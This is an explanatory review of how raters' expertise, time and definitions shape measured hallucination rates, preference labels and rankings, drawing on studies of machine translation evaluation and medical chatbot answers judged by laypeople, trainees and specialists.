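# How annotator expertise shapes measured error rates and preference data for language models

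## How a rater's knowledge enters an error rate or a preference label

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Measuring how often a model is wrong and training it to give better answers both depend on raters, also called annotators, who read a model's outputs and record a judgment on each. Raters can only record the errors they notice, so what they know affects both the error rates that researchers publish and the data that companies use to train their models.

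### Who the raters are and where their labels go

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no basis in the model's source material. A hallucination benchmark is a set of model outputs in which each output, or each section of an output, is labeled for whether it contains a hallucination. The measured error rate is the share of items that raters flagged, while the true error rate is the share that are in fact wrong. Researchers also use the labels to test software that detects hallucinations, so an error that raters missed also counts as a false alarm against any detector that finds it.

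Annotators' backgrounds differ a lot between studies. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, two native speakers per language with at least a bachelor's degree compared altered texts with their originals. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used three annotators with a background in language models, from the authoring team and its professional network, to judge answers from real conversations. A degree is plausibly enough for the first task because annotators have the original text. Whether a background in language models is enough for the second depends on what people asked the chatbot. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers to label chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections.

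A lay rater has no training in the field of the answers, an expert has such training, and a specialist has trained in the exact subfield. A cardiologist is an expert on a question about skin rashes and a specialist on one about heart rhythm. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language processing and found that the papers gave the annotators' level of expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%. Studies that evaluate model outputs documented their raters less well than studies that build datasets. Practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard but lacked the money or time to use them regularly, which explains some of the reliance on non-experts.

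Preference data come from a different task. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or ranks them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out what happens next:

1. Raters rank the outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness.
2. If several raters judged the same outputs, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The rankings serve to train a reward model, which predicts raters' choices and can give a score to any new output (usually by way of a formula that turns choices between pairs into scores).
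4. Developers train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

How much expertise a rater needs depends on what the choice is for. Coyne argues that raters need special qualifications when they supply evidence on a factual matter, but not when they stand in for the general public. A single click on "better answer" can mix the two roles, since an answer may be pleasant to read but wrong. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) adds that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only very good annotations can improve them further, and that experts willing to judge long answers are hard to hire.

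### Scoring a rater

The definitions here assume that the truth about every output is known. A rater's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real errors that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the rater leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. The wrong-answer approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct. It equals one minus sensitivity if the rater has to call every output right or wrong.

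Nobody has the full truth in practice, so researchers use a reference standard, which is the best set of labels they can get, typically from more careful or better qualified raters. These labels can also be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source. When a group of language models disagreed with a published label, two of the authors relabeled the example without seeing either label. They found wrong labels in 6.2% of the examples from the best dataset and 21.2% from the worst. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because the researchers did not recheck labels that the models agreed with.

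Adjudication is a further review that settles disagreements between raters. A third annotator or an expert may decide, or the raters may discuss the case. All of these methods cover only disagreements, so an error that every rater missed never gets reviewed. Cecil and Freedman addressed this by adding an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs or flags errors. Their adjudicators also reviewed sections that the human raters had passed but the LLM judge had flagged.

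### Agreement when errors are rare

Since the truth is out of reach, papers usually report how often raters agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them when errors are rare: two people who hardly ever flag anything will agree on nearly everything. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the two usual corrections. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

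where chance agreement is what the two would reach if each handed out the same number of flags at random. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead, and copes with more raters and with missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Here are two invented cases with 100 outputs and two raters each.

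| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 1 | 46 |
| Only the first flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second flags | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 91 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |

When errors are rare and each rater flags 5 outputs in 100, chance alone gives 90.5% agreement (0.05² + 0.95²). The raters agree on 92% of outputs, which is 1.5 points above chance out of a possible 9.5. Together the raters flag nine different outputs, but both flag only one of them.

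In real data, raw agreement can be high while alpha is low. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of annotators labeling before any review agreed on 85% of section labels, with an alpha of 0.15. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had raters check whether papers reported their annotators' country of origin, which papers rarely do. Agreement was 88.7% and alpha was −0.052. They caution against reading much into the negative value, because the estimate is unstable with so few positive cases. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) illustrates this instability with a toy example of six items with three ratings each, in which changing one label cuts alpha from 0.7 to 0.24 but lowers raw agreement only from 94.4% to 88.9%.

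A high kappa shows that raters agree, but as James points out, raters can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, two lay raters who overlook exactly the same errors will have a kappa of 1.

### The measured error rate

Let p be the true error rate. Flags come from two sources. A share p of the outputs is wrong, and the rater flags a fraction of those equal to the sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 − p, is correct, and the rater flags a fraction of those equal to 1 − specificity, by mistake. Adding the two gives

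measured error rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its raters have a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the measured error rate is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%. If the raters' sensitivity is 0.3, the measured rate for the same model is 0.03 + 0.045 = 7.5%. False alarms account for 4.5 of those 7.5 percentage points, so precision is only 40%.

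A measured error rate can also be correct when the individual labels are unreliable. With a sensitivity of 0.55, the same sum gives 5.5% + 4.5% = 10%, which is the true rate, although the raters missed 45% of the errors and 45% of their flags are wrong. These mistakes cancel out in the overall rate, but they remain in the labels and affect any error detector trained or tested on those labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for LLM judges. (They count a correct answer as the "positive" case, so "sensitivity" and "specificity" are swapped in their paper.) The direction of the bias depends on the true error rate. In their example, a judge misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. Its measured error rate is right on average when 25% of answers are wrong, too low when more are wrong and too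 high when fewer are. When a model is very accurate, most of the errors such a judge reports are false alarms. Solving the equation for p recovers the true rate, provided someone has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

### A ranking that flips

Rater mistakes shrink the gap between two models' measured error rates but leave their order right if the raters' sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model and add up to more than 1. Sensitivity often differs between models, however, even when the same raters judge them all, because models make different kinds of errors.

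Suppose lay raters catch 90% of plain errors (a wrong date, a contradiction) and 20% of specialist errors (a wrong drug interaction), and never mark a correct statement as an error.

| | Specialist errors | Plain errors | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 12% | 10% × 0.2 + 2% × 0.9 = 3.8% |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 3% × 0.2 + 5% × 0.9 = 5.1% |

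Model A is wrong 1.5 times as often as model B, but its measured error rate is lower because raters catch only 32% of its errors overall, compared with 64% of model B's.

Adding lay raters and taking a majority vote would make this worse. A panel of three who judge independently would catch 97% of plain errors but only 10% of specialist ones, because two of the three have to spot the same obscure mistake. The measured rates would become 3.0% and 5.2%, making the wrong ranking look more secure. If a flag from any one rater were enough, the panel would catch 49% of specialist errors, but with real raters, who sometimes flag correct answers, this rule would also produce many more false alarms.

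Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which two judges, both LLMs rather than people, reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Estimates based on the judgments of Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, respectively. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. They scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's, on a measure (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing.

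Preference labels have the same weakness. Suppose the lay raters compare two answers that are identical except that one contains a specialist error and the other a plain error. In 72% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8), they notice only the plain error and presumably choose the answer with the specialist one. In 2%, they notice only the specialist error. In the remaining 26%, they notice both or neither, and their choice depends on something else, such as tone. If the specialist error is the dangerous one, most of the labels favor the worse answer, and a language model trained to score well on the resulting reward model will learn to avoid the errors that lay people can see.

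### Four reasons for a miss

In every miss so far, the rater read the sentence carefully but lacked the knowledge to tell that it was false. Extra time helps such a rater only if the answer is easy to look up and understand.

An error missed for lack of time looks the same on the label sheet as one missed for lack of knowledge. In a review of work on how annotators respond to pay and deadlines, James reports that a flat fee per item rewards speed over accuracy and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may even raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

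Inattention also affects error rates. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where annotators marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions, only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks. Their carelessness mostly led to too many flags. Experts who reviewed a sample found no actual error in slightly over half of the marked passages. A second look can correct some inattention. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), on translation, found that raters who review existing annotations catch errors missed the first time. When raters catch such errors in their own work, they already had the knowledge to find them.

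Finally, the rater may define an error differently. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators classed a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. If the answer showed signs of hesitation, they classed it as an error instead. Under that rule, a model can lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without getting more answers right. The annotators applied the rule very consistently, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.98.

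Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a hallucination rate can depend on the definition of hallucination. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. One criterion flags anything the reference does not support, while a second flags only what contradicts the reference or is false. They give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference. The human annotator, using the second criterion, found hallucinations in 51% of 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, flagged 99% of the same answers under instructions written for the first criterion and 59% under instructions written for the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 54% under the first set, so the instructions alone did not determine what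 counted as an error.

These reasons are hard to tell apart after the fact. Cecil and Freedman say that their design cannot separate simple slips, such as fatigue or a click on the wrong button, from true disagreement. A comparison of crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) with experts may change all four at once, if the experts also get more time, better pay and different instructions. One simple check is to show raters the errors they missed. Some will see the mistake at once, which suggests they lacked time or attention. Others will still be unable to judge it, or will reply that they noticed it and did not think it counted.

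## Machine translation judged by crowd workers and by professional translators

In machine translation, the choice of raters has changed what researchers concluded. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as human translators did. When other researchers gave the same translations to professional translators, they concluded that the system was not as good as human translators.

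### The 2018 claim of human parity

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft arrived at its claim of parity between human and machine translation. Bilingual crowd workers scored both kinds of translation from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order. Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. Parity is therefore easier to reach with poor raters, because the scores come closer together when raters notice fewer errors. Microsoft ran quality checks on the workers but did not report what they knew about translation.

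Toral and colleagues had five people rank Microsoft's machine translation, Microsoft's human translation and Google Translate's output for each sentence. The raters saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighboring Chinese sentences in view. Two raters were professional Chinese–English translators. The other three were native Chinese speakers who did research on language processing and had no translation qualification. On 299 sentences from 41 articles, the professionals ranked the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's system (2.25 against 1.20 on a scale computed from the rankings). The researchers ranked it only slightly ahead (1.32 against 0.94), and that difference was not statistically significant even though they supplied more judgments. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25 between the two professionals and 0.13 among the researchers, so even the professionals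 often disagreed about a given sentence.

Two professionals is a small sample, and Microsoft's test had another weakness besides its raters. Half of the Chinese sentences had themselves been translated from English, and such text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, the five raters saw no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translator. Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed the crowd workers' original scores using only the sentences first written in Chinese, and the human translations scored significantly higher. The crowd workers had therefore noticed some of the difference, but including the translated sentences had obscured it.

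Context also affected professional translators' judgments. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators whether Microsoft's machine translation or a human translation better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the machine 37.0% of the time and the human 52.0%. In one article, the system gave a Hong Kong festival two different names in consecutive sentences, the second being "2016 Python Cultural Festival", an inconsistency visible only to someone who reads both sentences. These percentages rest on about 200 judgments each, from at most four translators, and Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that they had few raters.

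### Ten translations, four sets of ratings

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, worked on a much larger scale. They took translations from the 2020 round of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which ranks translation systems every year. For English–German and for Chinese–English they chose ten "systems" each, counting human translations as systems (three for German, two for Chinese). The texts came to 1,418 and 2,000 segments, a segment being roughly a sentence. They then compared four sets of ratings:

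- WMT's own scores from 0 to 100. For Chinese–English, crowd workers compared each output with a human translation in English. For English–German, a mix of researchers and translators compared it with the source.
- Scores from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) by crowd workers who saw the source, one rating per segment.
- Scores on the same 0–6 scale by six professional translators per language pair, three ratings per segment.
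- Error marking by six other professionals per language pair, also three ratings per segment.

For the error marking they used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a framework in which the rater highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Raters marked at most five errors per segment. The score for a segment is

MQM score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors,

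averaged over the raters, so lower is better. A segment with one mistranslated verb and two clumsy phrases scores 7. Matters of pure taste count for nothing, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25, the worst possible score. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and a clear separation of systems. The weight does not measure how much more a major error harms a reader.

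Some translations moved a long way between the four rankings.

| Translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, reworded human translation | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese–English, human translation B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese–English, DiDi_NLP (machine) | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP (machine) | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

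WMT, which scored only nine of the ten Chinese–English systems, had placed both of these human translations last. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. The German translation that rose from 10th to 3rd was unusual because linguists had reworded an existing translation as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

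### What moved the ranking

Missing context cannot explain these changes, since the raters in all four sets could see the surrounding document. The two sets of 0–6 scores come closest to isolating expertise, because the scale and the texts were the same. In English–German, the crowd workers gave the best human translation 5.31 and the worst machine system 4.85, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.32. The professionals' scores were 0.15 points lower for the human translation and 1.53 lower for the machine, as one would expect if crowd workers had overlooked many of the machine's errors. The professionals also supplied three times as many ratings per segment, which makes an average steadier but would not by itself lower one system's score by a point and a half.

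The effect of expertise on rank is less clear for German than for Chinese. The raters who ranked the reworded German translation 10th were researchers and translators, and crowd workers ranked it higher. WMT collected fewer than one rating for every two segments, and on different documents for different systems, so some of the climb from 10th to 3rd probably reflects noise in the initial ranking. For the Chinese–English translation, most of the climb (from 7th to 2nd) came when professionals replaced crowd workers on the same scale.

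Professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order whether they marked errors (MQM) or gave scores. In English–German, two neighboring systems swapped places, and in Chinese–English, MQM only broke a tie. The two methods agreed much less on single segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). Freitag and colleagues conclude that professional scores are good enough for a competition like WMT, but that MQM is needed to tell apart systems of similar quality.

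The professional ratings used as the reference standard also have limits. Individual professionals' MQM totals differed from the average by up to about 30%. Since professional translators both wrote and judged the human translations, shared habits may account for part of their preference for those translations.

The change of raters also changed how accurate automatic metrics appeared. These programs score a translation, usually by comparing it with a human one, and developers choose among them by how well they match human ratings. Almost all the metrics matched the professionals' MQM ranking better than WMT's human raters did, and in Chinese–English WMT's ranking correlated negatively with MQM. But the metrics did well only at ranking machine translation systems. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12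 in English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 in Chinese–English.

### Error span annotation at WMT

WMT has since moved toward error marking. In 2024 it introduced error span annotation (ESA), as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. An ESA rater highlights errors, marks each as minor or major without assigning a category, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The score determines the ranking, and the highlighting makes the rater look for errors before scoring.

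In 2025 WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) calls the annotators professionals, but their backgrounds varied. Professional translators judged Estonian, Icelandic, Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and Microsoft supplied translators or linguists for English–Japanese and English–Chinese. A university group that included students judged the three pairs involving Czech. For six others, including Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian, WMT used a "paid expert crowd", meaning bilingual native speakers who had performed well on an annotation platform.

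Human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included them. They did so in five of the six pairs judged by translators or linguists from the first two groups, but in only one of the other nine. The pairs also differ in language and in the quality of both the human and the machine translations, so this only hints that the old effect persists. Tom Kocmi, one of the organizers, told Slator, a translation industry trade outlet, that human translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure. He called claims of human parity unreliable.

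The Serbian data, which came from the paid crowd, provides more direct evidence of uneven annotation. A translation researcher who reviewed the marked errors found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages that annotators had marked as wrong. Kocmi and colleagues also report that annotators spent an average of 23 seconds per segment on English–Ukrainian, where segments had about 100 words or more.

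WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 evaluation would use a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text together. The task description set no qualification for the annotators. According to *In the Blind* (2026), 383 people took part and marked 561,481 errors.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the format with professional translators working from English into Japanese. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The average disagreement between two annotators fell from 20 to 17 points on the 100-point scale. However, the annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the better agreement doesn't prove that they caught more of the errors.

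### Whether trained non-professionals are enough

Two recent studies of English–Russian translation compared professionals, trained non-professionals and WMT's annotators. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-annotated part of the 2024 WMT data, covering seven machine systems and one human translation. The non-professionals were native Russian speakers with certified advanced English and training in ESA, but they were not required to have a degree or experience in translation. The 13 professionals had degrees in translation or linguistics and had passed a test and an interview.

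| Raters | Errors marked per segment | Median time per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 0.65 | 34 seconds |
| Trained non-professionals | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
| Professional translators | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |

Most of the increase in marked errors did not require translation credentials. The trained non-professionals followed nearly the same procedure as WMT's annotators, but took about four times as long and marked five times as many errors. The professionals took two and a half times as long as the non-professionals and marked 40% more errors. They also used a more detailed procedure and earned twice the hourly wage, so the extra errors they marked cannot be attributed to expertise alone. Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have the same people try every procedure.

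The extra marks separated the systems better than the WMT annotators' scores, which left seven of the eight translations statistically indistinguishable. The non-professionals' scores divided the eight into six groups and the professionals' into seven. The non-professionals ranked the human translation third, behind the systems Dubformer and Claude 3.5, while the professionals ranked it first, practically level with Dubformer. But when Popov and colleagues split the professionals' score into fluency and accuracy, the human translation led on fluency and trailed both systems on accuracy. Expert raters no longer favor human translations across the board, as they did in 2018 and 2021.

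A count of marked errors does not show how many are real. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Beyond Prompts*. They had three professionals independently annotate 600 translations, used two professionals' annotations as the reference standard, and scored all other annotators, including the third professional, against it. The non-professionals followed the same procedure as the professionals, viewing either several translations side by side or one at a time.

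| Rater | Recall | Precision | Recall, severe errors | Agreement on the better of two translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third professional | 47% | 44% | 65% | 75% |
| Non-professionals, side by side | 39% | 47% | 56% | 68% |
| Non-professionals, one at a time | 32% | 46% | 50% | 65% |
| WMT annotators | 12% | 62% | 27% | 43% |

The WMT annotators flagged few errors, and the professionals agreed with most of those flags. An error rate measured with such raters would be far too low, even though their individual flags are the most trustworthy in the table. The non-professionals were much closer to the third professional, especially when they could compare translations. Raters like these non-professionals are probably good enough to rank systems that differ clearly, if they get training and time. They are less suitable when the result depends on subtle errors, as when comparing a strong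 system with a human translator.

The third professional's recall of 47% shows how incomplete a single expert's list of errors can be. Popov and colleagues also tested an LLM judge that merges the error marks of three language models. It found 60% of the errors in the reference standard with a precision of 46%, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of a professional. When choosing the better of two translations, it agreed with the reference 69% of the time, slightly more often than the non-professionals but less often than the third professional.

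## Medical answers checked by laypeople, trainees and specialists

The translation studies mostly changed the raters' time, pay or procedure along with their expertise. Several medical studies come closer to changing expertise alone, because people with different training judged the same answers under the same instructions. Their main weaknesses are that they had few raters at each level of expertise and that it is hard to tell whether a rater who flagged a problem was right.

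### Three doctors and 70 drug questions

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a drug information center that answers doctors' questions about doses, side effects and interactions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 consecutive questions from 2023, nearly all about individual patients, to ChatGPT 3.5 in the original German. They compared its answers with those the center had sent, which a senior physician had approved.

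Three evaluators saw each question with both answers, unlabelled and in random order. They chose the better answer and said whether they had noticed any factual errors in either. The "beginner" was a resident (a doctor in specialist training) in internal medicine and clinical toxicology with one year of experience. The "advanced" evaluator was a resident in internal medicine with four years, and the "expert" was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years. Each level had only one evaluator, and all three co-wrote the paper.

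| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers flagged | 32 (45.7%) | 23 (32.9%) | 39 (55.7%) |
| Physicians' answers flagged | 4 (5.7%) | 5 (7.1%) | 12 (17.1%) |
| Physicians' answer preferred | 69 (98.6%) | 68 (97.1%) | 70 (100%) |

Krichevsky and colleagues write that the detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise. The expert flagged the most answers of both kinds, but the advanced evaluator flagged nine fewer chatbot answers than the beginner, who had a quarter of the experience. Perhaps the beginner raised more false alarms, or the advanced evaluator was more reluctant to call something an error. The beginner's training in toxicology, which is close to pharmacology, may also have helped more than three extra years of internal medicine. Nobody adjudicated the flags, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Alpha for the error flags was only 0.486.

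Differences in personal strictness can be larger than any of these. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, four clinicians checked whether a language model had named a suitable medical specialty for each diagnosis. One marked 9.15% of the model's choices as wrong, while the other three averaged 0.68%, although they did not all check the same cases. If the strict clinician had been the only senior one, the gap would have looked like an effect of seniority.

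The Hannover evaluators also differed over what counted as an error. Their comments show that they sometimes counted omissions, which probably affected the physicians' results most because their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against the chatbot's 186. A separate reviewer picked out the three most serious errors in the physicians' answers, and all three were omissions, such as not mentioning the bleeding risk of combining aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin. The most serious chatbot errors included false statements, for example that Actrapid, an insulin, is a painkiller. The expert's 12 flags on physicians' answers may reflect a higher standard for completeness as much as a better ability to spot false statements. This affects the main comparison, in which the chatbot's measured error rate was 8 times the physicians' according to the beginner, 4.6 times according to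 the advanced evaluator and 3.3 times according to the expert.

The three kinds of evaluator disagreed about which answers contained errors but almost always preferred the physicians' answer, so expertise seems to matter little to preference labels when one answer is much better. However, the evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so some of their agreement could come from a shared distrust of chatbots.

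### MedHalu: errors written on request

*MedHalu*, a benchmark of hallucinated answers to health questions, has more raters and a separate set of labels. So that they would know which answers were wrong, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 2,077 questions with correct answers from three existing datasets and told GPT-3.5 to write plausible but incorrect answers. Each instruction asked for an answer that contradicted an established fact, strayed from the question or contradicted itself. About a quarter of the answers in the benchmark (538) are labelled "no hallucination".

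Thirty laypeople and 30 experts, all recruited through the online platform Prolific, judged a sample of 500 answers. Each person had about two hours to judge 50 answers, and three people from each group judged each answer. Agarwal and colleagues defined an expert as someone with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and did not require a medical license or experience treating patients. Fourteen of the 30 experts had no higher degree.

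They scored both groups by macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the hallucinated answers and one for finding the clean answers. The two scores count equally, however many answers of each kind there are, so macro-F1 is high only if both are high. Someone who flagged every answer in MedHalu as hallucinated would be right 74% of the time and have an F1 of 0.85 on hallucinated answers but 0 on clean ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. Tossing a coin gives about 0.47.

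Laypeople reached 0.57 overall and experts 0.70, but the results by source are more informative. HealthQA contains short questions that medical experts wrote from articles on a health website. MedicationQA has short questions from the public, mostly about drugs. LiveQA has longer questions that the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The rows for coin tossing and for flagging everything are based on the assumption that the sample had the same mix of answers as the full benchmark.

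| | HealthQA | MedicationQA | LiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Laypeople, macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Coin toss, macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Experts, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| Laypeople, accuracy | 67% | 58% | 51% |
| Flagging everything, accuracy | 75% | 74% | 71% |

On LiveQA, the laypeople did no better than a coin and the experts not much better.

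Agarwal and colleagues report both accuracy and macro-recall, which allows rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Macro-recall is the plain average of the two, and accuracy is their average weighted by the shares of hallucinated and clean answers. On HealthQA, both groups wrongly flagged about 10% of clean answers, but experts caught about 78% of hallucinated answers and laypeople about 59%, as one would expect if the laypeople were just as careful but knew less. On LiveQA, experts caught about 60% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 44% of clean ones.

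Some of those false alarms may have been correct. The labels record what GPT-3.5 was told to write, which isn't always what it wrote. The paper prints prompts for the three kinds of hallucination but none for the clean answers. If a model wrote those too, some could contain unintended errors, and an expert who spotted one would be marked wrong. Conversely, one published example of a hallucination is evasive but hardly false. It answers a question about ear drops with "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you."

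Agarwal and colleagues defend the labels by reporting a kappa of 0.83 between them and the experts. But kappa can't exceed raw agreement, and the experts agreed with the labels at most 81% of the time, so the two figures can't describe the same judgments.

Errors that a model was told to make are probably easier to catch than ordinary ones. The example in the prompt tells parents to wait at least 24 hours before feeding a newborn and then spends several sentences justifying the advice. Without such an instruction, a model more often gets one detail wrong in an otherwise sound answer. Both groups would probably catch a smaller share of those errors, and the gap between the groups could be larger or smaller than in MedHalu.

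The raters could also look things up. Experts said they combined their knowledge with sources such as UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and the website of Britain's National Health Service. They had under two and a half minutes per answer, so knowing where to look was presumably part of their advantage.

### General pediatricians and lung specialists

A health degree is a low standard of expertise, so comparing doctors with each other is a stricter test of whether specialization matters. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025) asked 32 pediatricians and 32 pediatric pulmonologists (specialists in children's lungs) in Türkiye to judge ChatGPT-4o's answers to ten common questions about children's coughs. The doctors rated each answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as trustworthiness and danger, and said whether anything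 was wrong with it.

Across all ten questions, the pediatricians answered "yes, something is wrong" 35 times out of 320 (11%) and the pulmonologists 99 times out of 320 (31%). More pulmonologists than pediatricians answered yes on every question. Each group had 32 doctors, so one unusually strict doctor can't explain the gap.

Even so, the specialists may not have been more accurate. If three of the ten answers contained an error, pulmonologists who caught every error would flag 30% of the answers, and pediatricians who caught a third of the errors would flag 10%. If all ten answers were fine, pulmonologists with a false alarm rate of 31% and pediatricians with a rate of 11% would flag answers at nearly the same rates as in the first case. Çağlar and colleagues had no independent check on the answers and did not ask for reasons, and they acknowledge that some disagreement may reflect open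 clinical controversies.

The specialists also disagreed with each other. The answer with the most flags was about the best treatment for a cough, and 13 pulmonologists found something wrong with it while 19 did not. Either most of the specialists missed a real problem or a large minority saw one that wasn't there, so a single specialist's opinion would be a poor reference standard for these answers.

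The error flags also did not match the danger ratings. For the answer on how to stop a child coughing at night, the median danger rating was 8 out of 10 among pulmonologists and 4 among pediatricians. Yet only eight of the 32 pulmonologists said anything was wrong with the answer. Presumably some of them thought it was dangerous because of what it left out. A benchmark based only on error flags would have rated this answer among the better ones.

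Doctors may also be stricter when judging answers in their own field. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), physicians gave language models' answers a median harm score of 2 for internal medicine cases and 1 for those in most other specialties. The paper suggests that the reviewers, who were mostly internists, may have applied tougher standards to the field they knew best. It also cites earlier work in which models diagnosed internal medicine cases less accurately than others, so the answers may have been worse.

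### How laypeople judge inaccurate answers

People without medical training accept most inaccurate medical answers when they judge them unaided. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from the health website HealthTap, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy, then showed a selection to members of the public without naming the source.

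| | Called valid by laypeople | Mean trust, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

If every low-accuracy answer was wrong, the laypeople approved 87% of the wrong answers, which is a sensitivity of 13%. They approved 95% of the high-accuracy answers, which is their specificity. Together, these rates give a score of 0.08 on the scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment. The laypeople also said they were about as likely to follow the advice in low-accuracy answers as in doctors' answers.

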